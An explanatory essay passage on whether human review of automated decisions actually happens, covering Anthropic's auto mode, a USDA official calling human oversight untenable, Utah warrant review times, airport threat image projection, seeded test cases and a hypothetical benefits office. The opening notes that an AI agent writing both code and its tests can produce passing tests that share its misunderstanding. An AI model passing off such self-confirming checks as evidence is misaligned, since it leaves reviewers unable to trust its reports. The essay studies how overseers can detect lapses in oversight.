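Step-by-step approval has nearly disappeared inside Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison quotes staff as saying that "almost every single person uses auto mode", the setting with the automated check. They also consider the main risks far lower than those of an average human reviewer. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which passes the final approval of certain actions to a second agent. Osmani sees a wider shift, in which developers rely less on reading code and more on evidence the agent supplies, such as passing tests and screenshots.

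Test results can be better evidence than a quick look at the code, because a failing test is hard to overlook. They are less independent when the agent also wrote the test, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may write code and a test that share the misunderstanding, and the test will pass.

None of these accounts measures how thoroughly people read the finished code. The 1,053 testers judged single commands, and a reviewer with a whole pull request and no queue of approvals might do much better, unless they had too many pull requests to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If total review time stays the same, reviewers have 20% less time for each one, but a written policy that "a human reviews all code" would still be accurate.

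### An official who called human review "untenable"

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, that keeping a human in the loop for AI tasks is "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that the department has lost staff and contract support. Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to people.

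Under Rojas's conditions, agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and an agency should let them run without a person only if it has a good framework for managing risk, has analyzed its networks, and has a "demilitarized zone", a buffer that separates internal systems from outside ones. The agency should also monitor the networks and tools continuously.

These are sensible precautions against an agent that breaks something or gives an attacker access. They would help much less with mistakes the agent makes within its permissions. If an agent that is allowed to update payment records enters the wrong amount for a farmer, the network traffic will look normal. Rojas works in IT security and may not have had decisions about individuals in mind, but an agency that applied the same conditions to benefit claims would still need a way to find incorrect decisions.

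Other officials disagree. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended human involvement and compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences.

Rojas was expressing a view at a conference, and the remarks don't establish how the department actually uses its agents. But like the Dutch tax administration's admission, they are more informative than a routine assurance that a human reviews everything. If an agency keeps claiming human review after losing the reviewers, every new system it introduces starts with a gap between documented and actual review. Dropping the claim at least requires the agency to explain what it will do instead.

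## What monitoring could detect

If an agency claims that a person reviews every decision, someone has to check whether that review would catch a mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that audits of government fraud-detection tools should examine how people use them, as well as whether the model is accurate. An auditor can look for patterns in the records an office already keeps, or can test the reviewers. Checking records is cheaper and involves no deception, but suspicious patterns often have innocent explanations. Tests come closer to measuring *c*, the share of provable mistakes that a reviewer catches.

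### Signals in existing records

| Signal | What it would suggest | How it could mislead | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time per decision than the file takes to read | The reviewer skipped part of the file | Much of the text may be standard | Opening and decision times, file length |
| Sign-off without opening the file | The reviewer looked only at the score | The reviewer may have read a paper copy | Document and decision logs with a shared case number |
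| The same wording in many written reasons | The reviewer pasted them in | Similar cases deserve similar reasons | The text of all reasons, for agreements as well as overrides |
| Different override rates for similar cases | Some reviewers agree or disagree too readily | The cases may differ in ways the data omit | Random assignment, or detailed case data |
| Fewer overrides as workload rises | Reviewers stop checking under pressure | Busy days may bring easier cases | Daily caseloads, staffing and overrides |
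| Many reversals on appeal | The review missed errors | New evidence may have emerged, and few people appeal | Appeal outcomes, with the date of each document |
| Scores bunched on one side of the cutoff | Staff adjusted the inputs | A formula that adds points in steps produces clumps | Every saved version of the form |

Some of the best evidence on review times comes from search warrant applications in Utah, which involved no AI. Before American police search a home, a judge usually has to read an officer's sworn statement and decide whether it justifies a warrant. As with a risk score, the proposal comes from elsewhere and the judge signs off on it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed about 33,500 applications that police sent to 119 judges through an electronic system between 2017 and 2020. The system recorded when the judge opened each application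 and when they decided on it.

Judges approved 93% of applications at the first attempt. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and a tenth of the approvals took 57 seconds or less. The median approved statement had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read and a very fast reader, at 650 words a minute, 90 seconds.

The researchers tested several innocent explanations for the short approval times. Leaving out drunk-driving warrants, which are short and repetitive, raised the median only from 2:50 to 3:11. Leaving out resubmitted applications added three seconds. They also compared every statement with every other one and removed near-copies, which made the median slightly shorter.

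Their most striking result, a correlation of only 0.069 between a statement's length and the time the judge spent on it, is less convincing. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) De Figueiredo told UConn Today (2026) that this suggests judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading". But a few extreme values can distort this kind of correlation, and one approval in the data took 43 hours, presumably because the judge left the page open. The study's medians suggest that judges did spend longer on longer statements. The median statement about a motor vehicle offense had 659 words, and the median approval took 1 minute 58 seconds. For vice offenses, the figures were 1,416 words and 3 minutes 49 seconds. Reading the statements in full in those times would mean reading 335 and 371 words a minute, which is fast but possible.

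An auditor would therefore do better to compare the time spent on each case with its length and identify the reviews that nobody could have completed in that time. That still requires a benchmark, and de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long a warrant review should take. An office can estimate this by watching experienced staff work through some files properly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests doing this several times with the reviewers, using made-up data if necessary.

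Older records can also help show whether a problem predates the electronic system. Hasty warrant reviews did: a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues found a median of two minutes and 12 seconds across 84 observed warrant proceedings.

### Reviewers, appeals and cutoffs

In one Utah district, the slowest judges typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. This would be strong evidence if the judges had received similar cases, but assignment was far from random, and the researchers saw signs that officers timed their applications to reach particular judges. An office can rule out differences between cases as the explanation by assigning flagged cases at random, which takes almost no extra effort.

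The Utah data also had no text for the cases in which a judge had disagreed with the police, because police agencies kept rejected applications for only 20 to 180 days. Other offices could avoid this gap by keeping the file for each override, since they cannot learn from overrides without it.

Appeals are most useful when the auditor records why each decision changed. If a tribunal reverses a decision because of a payslip, the reviewer missed the payslip if it was in the file at sign-off, but did nothing wrong if it arrived later. A low reversal rate is weak evidence of good review where few people appeal, and no evidence where they can't, as with Poland's profiles. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also recommends tracking complaints and requests for human review, which may come from people who would never file a formal appeal.

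Moving a cutoff is a good way to check why claims bunch just below it. Suppose the benefits office finds an unusual number of claims at 68 and 69, just below its cutoff of 70. If it raises the cutoff to 75 and the bunch moves to 73 and 74, staff are almost certainly adjusting the inputs. If the bunch stays where it is, the formula probably produces it.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded cases for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that new American baggage scanners would randomly display images of fictional weapons and record how security staff responded. Many airports around the world now use this technique, known as *threat image projection*.

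The software picks between 1% and 4% of passenger bags and inserts a stored X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife into the image on the screen. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the item was planted, the screen shows this immediately, and the screener has to examine the bag again without it, since the bag could contain a real weapon. If nothing was planted, staff inspect the bag itself. The system records every planted item that the screener catches or misses.

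The test images also give screeners practice. Real bombs are extremely rare, and people are worse at finding things they almost never see. Reviewers of an accurate risk score have the same problem, because they rarely see an error.

The largest of these studies is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. To find out whether the scores were consistent, the researchers split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. This gives a reliability between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of luck. Reliability rises with the number of images. If one set of images has reliability *r*, a set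 *k* times as large has

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough to compare groups. Three times as many images would raise it to about 0.88. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any screener saw. The number rose because average scores passed 90% and the screeners became harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, but the data can't show which.

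In 1,184 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to get prohibited items through in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of them. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on these tests. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real objects, so someone who catches 90% of planted threats will probably catch less than 90% of real ones.

One reason may be that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The effect on detection was small. They estimate that screeners missed 11.7% of the images and would have missed 12.8% if every planted item had lain at a natural angle to the things around it.

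Planted images can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, describes a study in which screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. An office could compare results on seeded cases between busy and quiet days. Because it would choose the cases itself, it could make sure the ones on busy days were no easier.

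### What 14 missed errors would prove

The average screener in the European study saw 345 planted images in half a year, and no caseworker could review that many invented benefit claims in the same time. But it takes far fewer cases to discover that someone catches almost nothing than to rank people who are all fairly good.

Suppose a reviewer misses all 14 seeded errors. If the reviewer's true catch rate is *c*, the chance of missing one error is 1 − *c*, and the chance of missing all 14 is (1 − *c*)^14. At a catch rate of 20%, that is 0.8^14, or about 0.04, and it is smaller at higher catch rates. A catch rate of 20% or more is therefore unlikely.

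By the same standard, five misses in a row would rule out only catch rates above about 45%, while 30 in a row would rule out anything above about 10%. Mixed results are much less informative. A reviewer who catches ten of 14 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 42% to 92%. A small test can therefore show when a review has stopped working, but it can't distinguish a mediocre reviewer from an excellent one.

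The 4% is the chance that a reviewer who catches 20% of errors would miss all 14, not the chance that this reviewer is that good. If an agency tests 50 people who each catch 20%, about two of them will miss all 14 by chance. The calculation also assumes that the 14 cases are independent. If they were all versions of the same payslip problem, they would repeatedly test the same blind spot.

Reviewers also need to avoid false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person has to distinguish real problems from things that resemble them. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation will catch all 14 errors but do a lot of damage by rejecting the correct recommendations too. The office should therefore include some invented cases in which the software is right, and count how many of those the reviewer overrides. This is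 harder in airports, where screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid, so Buser and colleagues had no usable count of false alarms.

The seeded cases also have to cover the outcomes that reviewers check least carefully. The manager in the ICO's recruitment example, who barely looks at applications marked red, would get an excellent score if the employer planted errors only among applications marked green.

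### Running a test without hurting anyone

A fake bomb planted in a baggage scan is harmless because it exists only on the screen and disappears before anyone opens the bag. A benefits office can test its reviewers the same way with invented applicants. It hides the list of test cases from reviewers. When a reviewer signs off on one, the system intercepts the decision before it can trigger a letter, a payment or an investigation, and tells the reviewer that it was a test. The office must also keep these cases out of its statistics and any data the software learns from. The Dutch risk model, for example, learned from reviewers' decisions, so invented claims would have added nonexistent families to its training data.

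An office should never put a false score on a real person's file, because a reviewer who misses the error could hurt that person, and even one who catches it loses time on the case.

Some work is too urgent to test with invented cases. A fake report of child abuse takes up a call worker's time while a real child may be waiting, even if the system stops the report before an investigator is sent out. An agency can instead test reviewers on closed cases with known errors, in sessions set aside for that purpose. Because the reviewers will know they are being tested, a good result is only weak evidence of how they normally work, though a poor result is alarming. The same approach would suit judges, since a court can hardly schedule a hearing for a made-up case.

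### Tests that use real cases

In a *blind second review*, a colleague reads the whole file without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. EDPS distinguishes this from the more common practice of having a second person confirm or challenge the first decision, and notes that independent assessments reduce the influence of the first judgment.

If colleagues reread 200 flagged claims and find 40 provable mistakes, four of which the original reviewers had caught, the estimated catch rate is 10%. The true rate is probably lower, because both readers miss some mistakes that are hard to see. At 20 minutes per claim, the rereading takes about 67 hours.

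Rereading a sample of cases does not replace the original review. The EDPS points out that sampling finds errors only after the decision has taken effect, and doesn't help people whose cases are not in the sample. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient for meaningful human involvement under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance.

An office can also hide the recommendation from reviewers in a random share of flagged cases. If reviewers hold 98 of 100 claims when they see it and 70 of 100 when they don't, it accounts for about 28 of the 98 holds. The comparison measures the recommendation's influence, but someone still has to reread the files to find out which decisions were right. Withholding good advice can also do harm, as the Colorado child welfare trial suggests.

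Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the advice creates a record of what they initially thought. In the heart-recording experiment, that record showed that people had abandoned correct answers, which their final decisions alone would not have shown. The record loses its value if reviewers enter arbitrary answers to get to the next screen.

| Method | Where people have tried it | What remains a proposal |
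|---|---|---|
| Review times, repeated text, gaps between reviewers | Researchers, on Utah's warrants | Routine alerts inside an office |
| Seeded cases | Airports, routinely; Anthropic, with paid testers | Routine use in benefits, hiring and similar work |
| Blind second review | A Colorado experiment on unemployment claims, to compare drafts | Regular estimates of reviewers' catch rates |
| Withholding the recommendation | The Colorado child welfare trial | A small permanent share of cases |
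| Judgment first | Experiments; Allegheny's call workers, as part of their procedure | Use of the first answers in audits |
| Written reasons for agreeing, and audits of a sample of agreements | No example in these sources | *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends both |

Two regulators have suggested seeded cases for office work. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, and the Dutch authority both list "mystery shopping" as an option to consider. Neither describes an organization that has done it, and most of the evidence on how well seeded cases work comes from X-ray screening of luggage.

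### One office over seven months

Together, these signals can distinguish a good tool with attentive reviewers from oversight in name only. The hypothetical benefits office flags 100 claims a month and now adds ten seeded claims. A colleague from another office also rereads a mixed set of every override and 20 randomly chosen holds, without knowing the score or the decision.

In March the vendor connects the software to payroll records, and provable mistakes fall from 30 a month to five. In May the office allows less time for reviews. In July the manager, worried about the low override rate, asks for at least five overrides a month and reminds staff that the system logs whether they open each file.

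| Month | Overrides | Overrides upheld on rereading | Files opened | Median minutes per file | Seeded errors caught (of 10) | Errors found in 20 holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 29 | 28 | 98% | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| February | 28 | 27 | 97% | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| March | 5 | 5 | 98% | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| April | 5 | 5 | 97% | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| May | 2 | 2 | 61% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| June | 1 | 1 | 35% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
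| July | 6 | 1 | 90% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The largest fall in overrides, from 28 to five, is harmless because the software has improved and the staff are still checking it. In March the reviewers spend almost as long on each file as before and catch nine of the ten seeded errors, and the second reader upholds all five overrides.

The comparatively small drop in overrides, from five in April to one in June, reflects the collapse of the review. Staff open about a third of the files and catch one seeded error. If they were still catching 80% of errors, the chance of a result that poor would be about four in a million.

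In July two of the figures recover. Overrides rise to six and staff open 90% of the files. But they still spend only three minutes on each file and catch two seeded errors. The second reader upholds only one of the six overrides, so the manager's target has produced five releases that the files don't justify.

Rereading the holds is the least useful of these checks. It turns up three errors among 60 holds from May to July, compared with one among 80 before that, a difference that could easily be chance. When software is accurate, a sample of 20 decisions seldom contains a mistake. Seeded cases are most valuable then, because the office controls how many errors they contain.

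The seeded cases need updating, however. The software has had the payroll data since March, so a claim that contradicted an obvious payslip would now look odd. The office would have to invent more plausible mistakes, such as using the payroll records of someone else with the same name.

The program also takes a lot of time. From March it takes about 12 hours a month, compared with 33 for reading all 100 real claims properly. An office without that much time could stop rereading holds and keep the ten seeded claims, which take a little over three hours.

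### Objections to monitoring

When managers reward any measure, staff will put effort into raising it that does nothing for its purpose. The July figures are invented, but staff under pressure could easily produce them. The best protection is to reward things that are hard to fake. Anyone can open a file or add an override, but catching an error generally requires reading when staff don't know where it is. Staff can also game seeded cases by warning each other about them or learning what they look like. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

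Monitoring can also make oversight worse, because staff who feel watched may be reluctant to disagree with the tool, like Poland's counselors and some of Allegheny's call workers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says organizations can help prevent this through how they conduct and explain their monitoring. An office could tell staff that tests take place without revealing when, as airports do, and could report results for teams instead of individuals. Requiring staff to give a reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing would at least mean that overrides aren't the only decisions that create extra paperwork.

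These measures answer only part of the objection. Logging every click is intrusive and often shows only that someone had a document open. Ten seeded cases a month involve less surveillance and produce better evidence, so an office worried about its staff's privacy should arguably start with those. Penalizing individuals is hard to justify with either method. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, although in the last half-year of the European study no screener had seen enough images for their score to reach a reliability of 0.9.

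Many decisions also have no known right answer. De Figueiredo and colleagues couldn't say what share of Utah's warrants the judges should have rejected, because part of the legal standard requires judgment. Seeded cases can contain only clear mistakes, such as a criminal record that belongs to another person. A judge who catches all of these may still give a score far too much weight at sentencing. The test is still useful because someone who misses an obvious error is unlikely to catch subtle ones. For discretionary decisions, an office can have two people judge the same case independently, which shows how consistent they are but not whether they are right.

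The monitor may itself become nominal. An auditor can accept a monthly report without reading it as easily as a caseworker can accept a score without questioning it. The ICO expects organizations to report test results to senior management, but an office could meet that expectation by sending an email that nobody opens. EDPS discusses rotating the people who oversee the system and publishing test results. An outside body could also test the monitor by occasionally inserting a month of very poor, invented results into the report and seeing whether anyone reacts. Some final check will always go unchecked, but a rule that fixes the response in advance would depend less on the diligence of whoever reads the report.

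### Who should hold the results, and when to suspend a system

An office's manager shouldn't write its seeded cases or keep the answers, because the manager looks better when staff pass. The vendor has a similar interest. In the UK, the defense technology company QinetiQ creates and manages the planted images for cabin baggage, a program it has supported for more than 20 years. For decision systems, an outside auditor could similarly hold the seeded cases and the raw logs, while managers see results for each team and reviewers see their own. Publishing yearly catch rates would let outsiders check the claim that a person reviews every decision.

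The auditor also needs direct access to the records. Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt by choosing what to hand over. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that Utah's courts objected to proposed changes in how judges review electronic warrants, saying there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's rights. Outsiders would have struggled to produce such evidence without the courts' own timestamps. Utah's court administrators later helped the researchers obtain the data.

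A finding that reviewers can't open the file or have no power to change the outcome should lead to immediate suspension, without further testing. Statistical findings need a threshold, which the office should choose before it sees any results.

One possible rule is to suspend the system if reviewers catch fewer than five of ten seeded errors in each of two consecutive months. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would fail in about one of every 24,000 two-month periods, while those who catch 20% would fail 94% of the time. The rule would often miss mediocre reviewing, since reviewers who catch half of all errors would fail only 14% of the time. In the invented office, it would have suspended the system at the end of June, before the manager set a target for overrides.

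How an organization suspends a system should depend on what it can use instead. The benefits office can stop holding payments on the software's advice and return to its ordinary checks. A child welfare agency might lose useful information by turning off its scores, so it could keep them and require a second person to approve each decision. The ICO suggests arranging a fallback in advance, including a manual process, and agreeing how long it can run while developers fix the system. If only one reviewer fails, the remedy should be smaller. For example, the EU requires extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, while the airport continues to operate.

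After a suspension, the organization must also deal with its earlier decisions. The UK regulator warned in 2019 that decisions may legally count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The invented office would have to reread all 197 claims it held in May and June, because many of those families never had the review that the manual promised.
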